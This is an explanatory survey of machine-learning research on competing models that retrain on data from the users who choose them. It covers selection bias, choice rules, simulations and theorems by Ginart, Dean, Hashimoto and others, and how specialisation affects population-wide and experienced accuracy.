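# How Users' Choices Among Competing Models Shape What Each Model Learns

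## How users' choices decide what each model is trained on

Many online services run on machine-learning models that their operators keep retraining on data from their own users. Music services, search engines, review sites and AI assistants all do this to some degree. When several services offer much the same thing, people choose among them, usually based partly on which works best for them. The user's data then go to the chosen service and not to its rivals, so the next version of each model depends on who chose the last one. A small body of machine-learning research uses theorems and simulations to study what kinds of model such markets produce and whether users end up better or worse served.

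Here, a learner is a service provider that retrains its model on data from the users who choose it, and k is the number of learners in the market. *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) allows "users" to mean a single person who gives different tasks to different services, or a large public in which each data point comes from someone new. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two large language models, one good at creative tasks and the other at homework questions. The prompts each model receives may drift towards what it already does well, even if the same people use both.

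### The feedback loop

Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the simplest form of this loop in *Competing AI*. Each learner starts with a small batch of seed data, sampled at random from the whole population, such as a pilot project might collect. Users then arrive one at a time. Each has features x, which every learner can use, and a correct answer y, such as the restaurant that person would enjoy. All k learners predict y from x, and the user picks one learner. Only that learner receives the pair (x, y), adds it to its training data and retrains. Each user's choice therefore slightly changes the models that the next user chooses from.

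Small chance differences between the seed samples are enough to start the loop, because they make one model slightly better for some kind of user. Those users pick it more often, and their data improve it for people like them, which attracts more such people. Ginart and colleagues give the example of the review sites Yelp and Tripadvisor. People who leave reviews on Yelp are disproportionately those who prefer Yelp, so a model trained on those reviews learns their tastes.

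The scheme is simplified, as its inventors say. In practice, only some users give feedback, a learner that loses a user may still learn what the user asked, and users choose by reputation as well as current quality. The retraining step is common, though. Stanford University (2025) reported on a study led by Jennifer King, which found that six leading US companies feed user inputs back into their models. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool of the same name, said that it could deploy a new version of Tab, its model that suggests edits to programmers, and collect the data for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor was exploring versions tailored to particular organisations or types of work. Neither Cursor account shows the effect of competition, because each covers only one company's model and omits which models other programmers chose.

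### Selection bias that the models cause

A model's loss is its error for one user. For example, it can be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a predicted rating and the true one. The model's risk is its average loss over a stated set of users. The choice of set matters because a learner can compute the average only over its observed users, the ones who chose it. Retraining lowers that average but may raise the average over everyone else.

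Selection bias arises when the process that puts people into a sample is related to what the sample is meant to measure. The classic account is the economist James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1977), which traces the bias either to people selecting themselves into the sample or to analysts discarding some of them. In one of his examples, which resembles a market of learners, each migrant chooses whichever of K regions would give them the highest income. The wages recorded in a region therefore come from people who chose it because they would earn most there, and are a poor guide to what a randomly chosen person would earn there.

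A standard repair exists. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, analyse the practice of giving each training example a weight:

weight = (average chance of entering the sample) / (this example's chance of entering the sample)

An example with half the average chance of entering the sample counts double, so the expected weighted error equals the risk over the whole population. The method works only if every example has some chance of entering the sample and those chances can be estimated well. Analysts often estimate them by comparing the sample with a large pool of unlabelled data from the full population. Both conditions are hard for a competing learner to meet. If some users always go to a rival, no weight can restore their missing data. The chances also depend on the rivals' current models, so they change whenever anyone retrains.

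In a market of competing models, each new estimate is a new product, and users choose again in response to it. This differs from ordinary selection bias, where people's choices don't depend on the estimate. Heckman's migrants, for example, do not move because an economist has re-estimated a wage equation.

The general theory of models that alter their own data is called performative prediction. It replaces the fixed data distribution of textbook machine learning with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). With k learners, the data that reach each one depend on all k models together. The theory has two notions of a good model. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is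 performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when every model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), notes that in general neither property implies the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at such a point never provide evidence against the model, even if a better one exists.

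Much of that literature concerns people who change in response to a model, such as loan applicants who rearrange their finances to raise their credit score. In the markets considered here, the users stay the same and only their division among the learners changes.

### Three rules for how users choose

The strength of the bias depends on how closely users follow quality, and the literature works with three main choice rules.

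Ginart and colleagues use the softmax rule, also known as the logit or Boltzmann rule. Let qᵢ be 1 if learner i predicts correctly for this user and 0 if it does not. Then

P(user picks learner i) = exp(s·qᵢ) / [exp(s·q₁) + … + exp(s·qₖ)]

The number s is the users' selectivity. Suppose one of four learners is correct. A user picks that learner with probability eˢ/(eˢ + 3), which is 0.25 at s = 0 (pure chance), about 0.71 at s = 2 and over 0.99 at s = 8. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the choice is random at any s. According to Ginart and colleagues, users don't need to know the answer before they ask. Some side information about who is likely to be right is enough, and s measures how good this information is. When errors come in degrees, the negative of the loss replaces q. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) write the same rule with a noise level c = 1/s in *Improved Bayes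 Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*.

Su and Dean assume instead that users take the best model except for a random share z of the time:

P(user picks learner i) = (1 − z)·[1 if i has the lowest loss, otherwise 0] + z/k

With four learners and z = 0.2, a user chooses the model that is best for them with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. These probabilities stay the same even if the best model is only slightly better, whereas under softmax two nearly equal models attract nearly equal numbers of users.

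The third rule comes from Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, and replaces the random share with a habit share h. Each user has a fixed favourite learner, out of brand loyalty or familiarity or because friends use it, and current quality has no effect on who the favourite is:

P(user picks learner i) = h·[1 if i is the favourite, otherwise 0] + (1 − h)·[1 if i has the lowest loss, otherwise 0]

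A user whose favourite model is not the best one chooses the favourite with probability h and the best model with probability 1 − h.

Users who choose at random and users who choose by habit may both fail to pick the best service, but they affect training data differently. Under the random rule, every learner gets at least a small sample of all users. With four learners and z = 0.2, even the users a learner serves worst make one visit in twenty to it. Softmax also gives every learner some chance with every user, but that chance is small when users are selective. At s = 8, a learner that is wrong where one of its three rivals is right gets that user about once in 3,000 times. Under the habit rule the chance can be exactly zero, which reweighting cannot repair. Habit can also leave a model failing outside its own user base even where one model could serve everyone well.

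The letter α means different things in these papers. It is the selectivity in Ginart and colleagues and in *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022). In Dean and colleagues it is the share of a user group's activity that goes to a given learner, in Narang and colleagues the share of users who favour a given platform, and in Jagadeesan and colleagues the lowest error that any prediction can achieve on a given input. To avoid confusion, this report writes s for α in Ginart and colleagues, z for ζ in Su and Dean, and h for τ in Narang and colleagues.

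### Two models on an interval

Su and Dean give an example that can be worked out by hand. Users are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which might represent a range of taste from one kind of music to another. A model is a single number θ, and its loss for a user at x is the squared distance (x − θ)². A learner with no rivals would do best by choosing θ = 0.5, the average user's position, where its risk (average loss) is 1/12, or about 0.083.

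Now let there be two learners, with models at 0.4 and 0.5, and let every user pick the nearer one (z = 0). The halfway point, 0.45, divides the public. Each learner retrains by moving its model to the average position of its observed users, since the average minimises squared distance. The users from 0 to 0.45 have their average at 0.225, and those from 0.45 to 1 at 0.725. With the models in these new places the halfway point is 0.475, so the users between 0.45 and 0.475 switch to the left-hand learner. Retraining on the new division gives 0.2375 and 0.7375. Every round halves the boundary's distance from 0.5, and the models approach 0.25 and 0.75, where each sits in the middle of its own half and retraining changes nothing. (The procedure is the same as k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups.)

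| Stage | Models | Boundary | Loss on own users (left, right) | Loss over everyone (left, right) | Experienced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 0.5 | none | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Two learners, start | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.048, 0.076 | 0.093, 0.083 | 0.063 |
| After one retraining | 0.225 and 0.725 | 0.475 | 0.0190, 0.0231 | 0.159, 0.134 | 0.0211 |
| After two | 0.2375 and 0.7375 | 0.4875 | 0.0198, 0.0219 | 0.152, 0.140 | 0.0209 |
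| At rest | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0208, 0.0208 | 0.146, 0.146 | 0.0208 |

Experienced loss is the average, over all users, of the loss from the model each user chose. It falls by three quarters, from 1/12 with a single model to 1/48 with two specialised ones. But the loss either model would have if it served everyone rises from 1/12 to 7/48. A model at 0.25 is close to users in the lower half of the interval and farther from those in the upper half, where its average loss is 13/48, thirteen times the average for its own users.

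The right-hand learner's first round also illustrates Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering. Retraining on the users it already has cuts the learner's loss from 0.076 to 0.0252, which is learning. The users between 0.45 and 0.475, who are among those it now serves worst, then leave for the other learner, and its loss drops further, to 0.0231, with no change in the model. This second drop is steering, because the model has shifted the data towards cases on which it does well. The two effects can't be distinguished from the learner's error rate alone.

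If users chose less carefully, the models would end up closer together. With a fifth of choices made at random (z = 0.2), each learner would keep receiving some data from the far half of the interval, and the models would settle at 0.3 and 0.7. Each model would then do better on the whole population, with a loss of 0.123. Experienced loss would be about 0.043, roughly double what it is when everyone picks the nearer model, mostly because some users would now choose the farther one.

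### Three measures of success

The last three columns of the table correspond to three ways of judging such a market, and papers that seem to contradict each other often use different ones.

A learner can measure its accuracy for observed users from its own records, and ordinary retraining improves that accuracy. But the measure covers only one learner at a time and can give a misleading picture of the market. In the example, the left-hand learner's loss on its own users rises slightly after the first retraining, from 0.0190 to 0.0208, because it takes on more distant users. Those users benefit from switching, and experienced loss keeps falling.

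Whole-population accuracy is how well one model would do on all users, including those who never chose it. As Ginart and colleagues point out, it matters to a company that hopes to attract new customers. It also matters to anyone who might lose the freedom to choose. If the learner at 0.75 closed down, its users would be left with a model at 0.25 that had never received any data from them.

Experienced quality is the average accuracy that users get from the model they chose, which Kwon and colleagues call quality of experience. Experienced loss is the same thing measured as error, which Jagadeesan and colleagues call social loss. Kwon and colleagues show that when users choose at random, experienced quality equals the average whole-population accuracy of the available models. When users favour the better model, it can be much higher. Su and Dean likewise prove that, under their rule, experienced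 loss is at least what perfectly careful users would get and at most what users choosing at random would get. The gap between these bounds depends on how much the models differ, so specialisation can help users while making every model worse for the population as a whole.

Su and Dean aim to minimise experienced loss. If users always pick the nearer of two models, that loss is lowest with the models at 0.25 and 0.75. Narang and colleagues judge each learner by its risk over the full population, and by that measure both of these models are worse than a single model at 0.5.

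## The 2021 Stanford simulations of competing classifiers

Ginart and colleagues, then all at Stanford University, simulated the same kind of market as the interval example, but they used standard real-world datasets and varied how well users chose the model that suited them. They measured experienced quality, which is the accuracy users got from the models they picked, as well as each model's accuracy on the whole population. As users became more selective, the average model became less accurate for the whole population, but experienced quality rose. With the total number of users fixed, experienced quality could also be highest with an intermediate number of models.

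### The design

Each simulated market drew its users from one of three datasets. The classifiers had to recognise one of five hand postures from a set of points in space (Postures), predict from personal details whether a person's income was high or low (Adult Income), or sort small pictures of clothing into ten types (FashionMNIST). Each record represented one user, who appeared once and chose among the competing classifiers by the softmax rule.

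The learners were mainly nearest-neighbour learners and small neural networks with one hidden layer. A nearest-neighbour learner stores every example it receives and gives each new user the answer from the most similar stored example. Within a market, every learner used the same algorithm and settings and started with just enough seed data to beat random guessing by a few percentage points.

| | Postures | Adult Income | FashionMNIST |
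|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Seed examples per learner | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Rounds, nearest-neighbour | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Rounds, neural networks | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 16 | 64 | 400 |
| New examples between network retrainings | 4 | 32 | 500 |

A learner in a crowded market could do badly because it has too little data or because its data is biased. To separate these effects, Ginart and colleagues ran a control in which users chose as before, but the winning learner received a random user's data instead of the chooser's. Learners still gained one example for every user they won, but the examples were a fair sample of the user population. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions is therefore the effect of selection. The researchers ran each simulation five times.

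### How the learners divided the users

With four learners and random choice (s = 0), all the models had close to average accuracy on every class. Differences appeared at s = 2 and were large at s = 8. On Postures, three of the four neural networks each became good at a single posture ("stop", "fist" and "fingers"), and the fourth specialized in both "point" and "grab". Each network did poorly on the other postures. On Adult Income, with eight networks competing, one came to do better on men as selectivity rose, and another came to do better on women at higher selectivity. None of the learners had the goal of specializing or any information about its rivals.

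For any number of learners, accuracy on the whole population fell relative to the control as users became more selective. The fall was largest at intermediate numbers of learners. Ginart and colleagues attribute this to the fixed supply of users, since in a very crowded market each learner receives so few examples that selection has little chance to bias it. The pattern also held for logistic regression, a simpler kind of classifier.

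The choice rule accounts for part of this division. Under softmax, a user's choice depends on whether each model is right, so the choice carries information about the answer. If five models ignored their input and each always named a different posture, a user making a fist would pick the "fist" model with probability 0.65 at s = 2 and 0.999 at s = 8. At s = 8, experienced quality would be almost perfect, though no model had learned anything about hands. The "fist" model's training data would also be nearly all fists, which would reinforce its constant answer. High selectivity therefore suits cases where people know roughly what they want, such as a diner who knows which site shares their taste. It suits medical diagnosis much less, because the patient has little idea which answer is right.

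### Why too few and too many learners both hurt

Experienced quality, which Ginart and colleagues averaged over all rounds, rose with selectivity, but adding learners did not always improve it. For nearest-neighbour learners on Postures, it peaked at 16 learners. Each added learner lowered experienced quality when selectivity was close to zero and raised it when selectivity was very high.

An extra learner gives users another chance of finding a model that is right for them, which helps more the better they are at spotting such a model. But it also takes users, and therefore data, from the other learners. In the Postures market with 2,000 rounds, 16 learners gained an average of 125 examples each, and 200 learners would have gained ten each.

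Ginart and colleagues prove a version of this result, their Theorem 4.4, for problems with two possible answers. Let A₁ be the accuracy of a single learner after some number of rounds, and A₂ the average whole-population accuracy of two learners who share the same stream of users. The cost of splitting the data is δ = A₁ − A₂. A learner with only its seed data is right with probability ½ + ε. The theorem has four assumptions:

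- Seed data alone give weak models (ε < 1/14, so under 57.2% accuracy).
- Splitting the data costs something, but not too much (0 < δ < 1/6).
- The learners are not right and wrong on the same users too often. Formally, the covariance ρ between one learner being right and another being right is below A − A² − 6δ, where A is the competing learners' average accuracy.
- More data make a learner more accurate on average.

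Then there is a range of selectivity in which the best number of learners is more than one but finite. It includes at least the values

log[(A₁ − A₂² − ρ) / (A₁ − A₂² − ρ − 2δ)] < s < log[(1 − 4ε)A₁ / (1 − A₁)]

The proof compares markets with one, two and endlessly many learners. In the last of these, almost no learner has ever had a user, so people choose among models that have seen only seed data. Ginart and colleagues illustrate the theorem with A₁ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0. Two learners are then both right for 72% of users, and exactly one is right for another 25.5%, who find it with probability eˢ/(eˢ + 1). Experienced quality works out as follows:

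| Selectivity s | One learner | Two learners | Endlessly many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 77% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Ginart and colleagues give the range for these numbers as 0.65 to 1.97. The upper end is right, but their formula gives 0.83 for the lower end, and at s = 0.7 two learners would still serve users slightly worse than one. The example also fails the theorem's covariance condition, which here would require ρ to be below about −0.17. That condition is strict. With 85% accuracy and independent errors, it holds only if splitting the data lowers each learner's accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the peak in the table follows directly from the choice rule. In this example, two learners beat both alternatives from s = 0.83 up to about 3.2.

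In the last column, at s = 4, users choosing among countless models that are each right 55% of the time get the right answer 99% of the time, and nearly all of that accuracy comes from what the users already know.

The best number of learners also depends on how much data is available. As users accumulate, δ shrinks, and a second learner becomes worthwhile at a lower level of selectivity. A market of 16 learners may be the best for 2,000 people but too small for two million. In Dean and colleagues' model, each learner minimises its users' true average loss without having to estimate it from a sample. Splitting users among more learners therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, and adding learners can raise welfare without the limit set by scarce data.

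Pooling would remove the disadvantage of split data, but firms may not agree to it. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, model two firms whose machines, such as warehouse robots, become more productive as they gather data in use. If the market price is fixed, pooling the data raises total welfare whenever extra data still help. If the firms' output affects the price, pooling makes both firms produce more, and the price falls. With fleets of fixed size, the firms gain from pooling only if the larger output brings the industry more revenue, which depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. The model covers only the amount of data each firm has. It does not include users who choose a firm for its quality and thereby bias what that firm learns.

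### A version in which users learn by trial

Softmax users need some advance sign of which model is right. Ginart and colleagues dropped that requirement in a second set of simulations, which used recommender systems. Each simulation had 64 users and 12 items, and randomly assigned each user a fixed probability of responding to each item. In each of 200,000 rounds, one user picked a recommender, the recommender showed one item, and only that recommender received data on whether the user responded.

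On the nth visit, a user tried a random recommender with probability n^(−0.3), and otherwise returned to the one that had served them best so far. The probability of a random choice was about 50% on the tenth visit and still about 9% at the end of the run, when an average user had made over 3,000 visits. The recommenders experimented with items in a similar way, and used matrix factorisation, a standard method that predicts a person's response to an item from patterns in all the responses so far.

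The recommender results matched those of the classifiers. Competition lowered the chance that a randomly drawn user would respond to a given recommender's suggestion, compared with a control in which the winner served a random user. Users again experienced the highest quality with an intermediate number of recommenders. These results are better evidence for the feedback loop than the Postures result, because users had no advance information about the right answer and had to discover which service suited them. Specialisation also persisted even though every user kept making some exploratory visits to every recommender.

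### Worst cases

The other three theorems concern whole-population risk. Each proves that competition is harmful for some population, but not how common such populations are. Below, Rₖ is the whole-population risk of k competing learners after a very long time, averaged over the learners. R₁ is the same risk for a learner without rivals, and m is the number of seed examples per learner.

Theorem 4.1 assumes that users always choose a correct model if there is one (infinite selectivity). It covers flexible methods, such as nearest-neighbour, whose error with unlimited data is at most a constant multiple of the Bayes risk, the lowest error any model could reach with the available features. Under these conditions, for any seed size and any k > 1, there is a population for which Rₖ/R₁ is infinite.

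The proof uses a population in which a fraction 1/m of users have x = 1 and need the answer 1, while everyone else has x = 0 and needs the answer 0. With two learners and five seed examples each, one user in five is of the rare type. A given learner's seed data contain no rare users with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and its rival's contain at least one with probability 0.67. When both happen, the learner cannot give the answer 1, so every rare user goes to the rival. The learner never receives data from these users and remains wrong for 20% of the population. Averaged over all possible seed sets, a competing learner's risk is therefore at least 0.044. The ratio of this risk to a single learner's is infinite only because the single learner's error falls to zero.

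**Theorem 4.2** allows imperfect choice. It assumes two nearest-neighbour learners, at least two seed examples each, and selectivity above log 2, or about 0.69. For some population,

R₂/R₁ ≥ 1 + [1/(54√(2m))] · [8/(9√m)]^(m/2) · [1 − 2/(2 + eˢ)]²

Here all users look alike to the learners, but two thirds need the answer 1 and one third need 0. The best single model always answers 1 and has a risk of 1/3. If one learner's seed data happens to be mostly 0s, it answers 0 and attracts the minority. At s = 2, 79% of the users it attracts need a 0, so it keeps answering 0. Its error rate on its own users would be 21%, lower than any model can achieve on the whole population, but it would be wrong for 67% of that population.

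The formula guarantees only a tiny penalty, a ratio of 1.002 with three seed examples and s = 2. The figure is this low because some steps in the proof are loose. A direct calculation for the same population gives at least a 28% chance that the two learners settle permanently on opposite answers, which makes the ratio at least 1.14.

**Theorem 4.3** covers ordinary least squares regression with squared error as the loss, where answers are a linear function of the features plus noise that averages zero. When users choose perfectly, Rₖ/R₁ is at least 2k/(k + 1) for some populations, whatever the seed size. This bound is 4/3 for two learners and approaches 2 as k grows.

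The proof uses the same population as the interval example, in which every user has the same features and the right answers are spread evenly over a range. It puts the resting models in slightly wrong places. For two learners on the interval from 0 to 1, it puts them at 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 1/4 and 3/4. With the right positions, the ratio is 2 − 1/k² for k learners, or 7/4 for two. The published bound is therefore true but understates the penalty.

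All of these results use whole-population risk. Experienced loss in the same three populations is very different:

| Population, with two learners | Risk of one learner without rivals | Average whole-population risk under competition | Experienced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare type, five seeds, perfect choice | 0 | at least 0.044 | 0 |
| Two thirds need 1, s = 2, learners settled on opposite answers | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
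| Even spread from 0 to 1, perfect choice | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.021 |

Users lose nothing in the first case and gain a great deal in the other two, where people who look alike need different answers, so no single model can serve them all. The rare-type population is a case of overspecialisation, in which a model fails on some people even though a single model could have served everyone well.

Real datasets lie between these constructions. In Postures, the points do carry information about the posture, so a network trained on fair data could learn all five postures. Ginart and colleagues did not pick their datasets to be difficult, yet whole-population accuracy fell on each of them, which suggests that the direction of the effect is typical. The ratios in the theorems do not indicate how large the effect usually is.

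### Seed data as protection

A company worried about specialising by accident could collect a larger random sample before it launches. Ginart and colleagues suggest that this may work well for nearest-neighbour methods, because the penalty in Theorem 4.2 shrinks very quickly as m grows. For linear regression it may help less. A second part of Theorem 4.3, which holds for any selectivity above zero, gives a ratio of at least 1 + 1/(7056·m^(3/2)), which shrinks far more slowly. (The appendix restates the constant as 3567. Either way, the guaranteed penalty with three seed examples is below a hundredth of one per cent.)

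These formulas, however, are lower bounds on the harm competition can do. The bounds weaken as m grows, but that does not limit the harm. The populations in the proofs are more informative.

In the case where two thirds of users need the answer 1, seed data do protect against the feedback loop. The chance that a learner starts with the wrong majority is about one in four with three seed examples, one in eight with 11, and one in 3,500 with 101. If both learners start with the right answer, they make identical predictions, so users have no reason to prefer either and the loop does not start.

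On the evenly spread interval, seed data only delay the sorting of users among models. Users there need different answers, so any small difference between the models begins to sort them, and a larger seed set takes more new data to outweigh. The proof of the 7056 bound contains a plainer example. Half the users need the answer 0, and half need a number so large that even slightly selective users always go to the closer model. The learner with the highest starting estimate then collects all the users who need the large number, and the one with the lowest collects all the others. Any remaining learners never receive another user. The two learners that still receive users end up with twice the lowest possible risk, which alone makes Rₖ/R₁ at least 1 + 2/k, or 1.5 with four learners, for any seed size. Ginart and colleagues reach this term in the last line of their proof but leave it out of the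 theorem.

Seed data can prevent specialisation caused by chance errors, but not specialisation caused by real differences between users. The simulations are consistent with this, since learners on FashionMNIST specialised even though each started with 100 examples. Ginart and colleagues report only one seed size per dataset, so the experiments don't show how much more seed data would have been enough to prevent this.

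### Limits and later evidence

Most of the simulated users appear once and supply one data point. That is reasonable for a service that many people use infrequently, but less so for an AI assistant that the same person uses every day. The recommender version covers repeated use, but only for a small, artificial population.

The learners differ only in their data and can't act strategically by setting prices, merging, aiming for a niche or buying data. Kwon and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2021 paper, later added data purchases. Strategy could change the outcome. Ginart and colleagues cite earlier work by Dong and colleagues (2019) in which two firms competing for data tend towards monopoly, which harms consumers.

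The simulations also assume that the chosen learner always receives the correct answer, even when its own prediction was wrong. In practice, a diner who disliked a recommended restaurant may never say which one they would have enjoyed. The assumption probably causes the simulations to understate specialisation, because each misdirected user gives the learner information about people it serves badly.

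Narang and colleagues later confirmed the loss of whole-population accuracy under their habit rule, in models that predicted employment from US census records, the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and people's film ratings. Small neural networks behaved like the linear models on the census task. Narang and colleagues also note that the 2021 theorems prove that gaps exist for learners that retrain on all their data at once, but not that learners that update after each user end up with such gaps.

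*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026), a preprint from January, adds less than its title suggests. Li simulated eight learners that forecast cryptocurrency prices, weather, traffic and three other series under changing conditions, such as clear or rainy weather. In each round, only the learner with the best result updated. Li scored specialisation from 0, for a learner with no preference among conditions, to 1, for a learner committed to one. The average score was 0.75, but the learners' rewards included a bonus of up to 30% for performing in their preferred condition. Without the bonus, the score was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that picked their forecasting methods at random.

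The gap between 0.13 and 0.33 is some evidence that updating only the winner is enough to divide the work a little. The simulation has no users, so the gap is not direct evidence about users' choices. The score tracks where a learner has won, which is not one of the three measures of success. Every learner could see the current condition and keep a separate favourite method for each condition, so one learner might have done as well alone. Li lists that comparison as missing. Two of the three rival algorithms in Li's results have identical scores on all four series reported, which looks like a mistake.

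## User groups that move between services: why each ends up with one learner

Most users in the Stanford simulations chose a service only once. Other models represent groups of users, such as age groups or speakers of a dialect, that gradually shift from one service to another. In the most general of these models, by Dean and colleagues, each group normally ends up with a single learner, and users' average loss falls as this happens. If there is only one service, the same feedback can instead cause a group to leave.

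### A single learner whose users can leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that retrains in every round to minimise the average loss over its current users. Larger groups therefore count for more. Each group changes in size as follows:

users in the next round = current users × share who stay + newcomers

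The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's risk rises. Hashimoto and colleagues judged the outcome by the risk of the worst-served group, because the average risk can be low even when a minority is served badly.

One of their examples has two groups, whose ideal models are −1 and 1. The loss is the squared distance from the ideal, and a group with risk R keeps a share e^(−R) of its users each round. When the groups are equal, the learner chooses 0 and each group has a risk of 1. Now suppose that by chance the group at −1 has 98 users and the group at 1 has 102. The model moves to 0.02, which gives the larger group a risk of 0.96 and the smaller one 1.04. After some users leave and 63 new ones join each group, the groups have about 102.2 and 97.8 users. The gap keeps growing, at first by about 10% a round, until the model is almost at the larger group's ideal. The smaller group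 then has a risk of about 4 and loses about 98% of its users each round.

Newcomers can prevent this. If the share of users who stay were e^(−2R), 86% of users at any time would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, so a small gap would shrink by about a third each round.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task in which one dividing line worked well for both groups, but the best line for each group classified only half of the other group correctly. The groups started out equal in size, and accuracy was similar for both. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

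Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it. Badly served users then count most, even if the learner doesn't know which group they belong to. The method needs only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. In the classification task, this kept accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the remedy on text autocompletion, with models trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They collected feedback from 1,000 crowd workers, each of whom copied out ten tweets in an assigned dialect, and used this feedback to simulate who would leave. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. These figures come from what people said after a short task, not from real departures. The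 researchers also acknowledge that faulty or malicious data have high losses too, and can look like a minority group.

### When groups can coexist

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, treat a single learner's users as competing species, with accuracy in the role of biological fitness. A group's share of the users, p, grows if the model is more accurate for that group than for the average user:

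rate of change of p = p × (accuracy for the group − average accuracy for all current users)

The main theorem assumes that the learner always deploys the most accurate model in its class for the current mix of users, and that each group has a different best model. Under these assumptions, average accuracy never falls, and only one group remains in any stable state. States with more than one group can exist, but a small disturbance ends them.

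The proof uses the fact that any fixed model's average accuracy is a straight-line function of the mix of users. The learner always picks the best model for the mix, so its accuracy follows the upper edge of many straight lines. That edge is convex, so it sags in the middle and peaks at the ends, where only one group is left.

Average accuracy here covers only the people who still use the service, so it can rise when badly served people leave. In one of Saig and Rosenfeld's examples, a model is 97% accurate for a group that makes up 70% of users and 78% accurate for the rest, an average of 91%. If the smaller group disappeared, the average would rise to at least 97%. The theorem is stricter than Hashimoto and colleagues' result because its population model has no steady supply of newcomers to rebuild a shrinking group.

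Imperfect learning can let groups share a learner. In an experiment with handwritten digits, one group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd ones, and a fifth of the labels on each group's common digits were wrong. A neural network that memorised its training data needed data from both groups, because each supplied correctly labelled examples of the digits that were mislabelled in the other. The mix was stable, and accuracy reached 80.4%, while the wrong labels limited it to at most 84%.

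A second experiment used ordinary photographs for one group and mirror images for the other. Accuracy was 92.6% with one group alone and 93.5% with equal numbers of both, because the mirror images served as extra training data. Although both groups did best together, the mix was unstable because whichever group happened to grow got the more accurate model.

Saig and Rosenfeld stabilised it by training as if the mix were off target by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the target is half and half and a group has grown to 60%, the learner weights that group's data as if the group were 40%. Each of the group's examples gets the weight (2p* − p)/p, where p is the group's current share and p* is its target share. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) Unlike robust training, the method requires the learner to know the groups and the target. Both experiments used real images but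 simulated the users' behaviour.

### Several learners and a total risk that never rises

With rivals in the market, a badly served group can move to one of them and take its data along. Dean and colleagues divide the public into groups of fixed size. A group may be an age band, a single person or one type of task, and it can divide its usage among k learners. They judge the market by its total risk:

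total risk = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · aᵢⱼ · Rᵢ(θⱼ)

Here wᵢ is group i's share of the population, aᵢⱼ is the share of its usage that goes to learner j, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) is the risk of learner j's model for that group. Total risk therefore equals experienced loss, and Dean and colleagues treat a lower value as higher social welfare. Total risk can fall even as one group's risk rises, if another group gains enough. Narang and colleagues point out that such measures also leave out accuracy on the whole population.

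The two sides take turns. Groups shift their usage so that, with the models fixed, their own average risk does not rise. Learners then change their models so that, with usage fixed, the average risk over their observed users does not rise. Neither side plans ahead, and the learners don't know which group a user belongs to. A typical rule for the groups is called multiplicative weights:

new aᵢⱼ ∝ old aᵢⱼ · exp(−γ · Rᵢ(θⱼ))

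The number γ sets how fast usage shifts. This rule resembles softmax, but its effects accumulate over rounds. Suppose one of two learners has a risk 0.1 lower than the other's for some group in every round. Under softmax with s = 1, its share of the group's usage stays at about 52%. Under multiplicative weights with γ = 1, its share rises from half to 99% in 46 rounds.

Total risk never rises under these rules. It equals the sum of the groups' average risks, each weighted by the group's size, and no term in this sum rises when groups shift their usage. It also equals the sum of the learners' average risks over their observed users, each weighted by the learner's share of all usage, and no term in that sum rises when learners retrain.

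A single group's risk can still rise, for example when its learner retrains to suit new arrivals. A learner's average risk can also rise when it gains users who are harder to serve, as happened to the left-hand learner in the interval example.

### Why stable states are segmented

A resting state is stable if the market stays close to it after any small disturbance. Dean and colleagues link stability to total risk, but they assume a stronger condition than before. If one side stops changing, the other must keep improving until it reaches its lowest possible risk. Multiplicative weights and gradient descent (with suitable step sizes) both meet this condition. A group does not meet it if it always gives 20% of its usage to one learner, or if it switches only for a large improvement.

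Under that condition, a resting state that is not a local minimum of total risk is unstable, because some small disturbance moves the market to a lower total risk, from which it can't return. If the state is an isolated local minimum, the market returns to it after a small disturbance.

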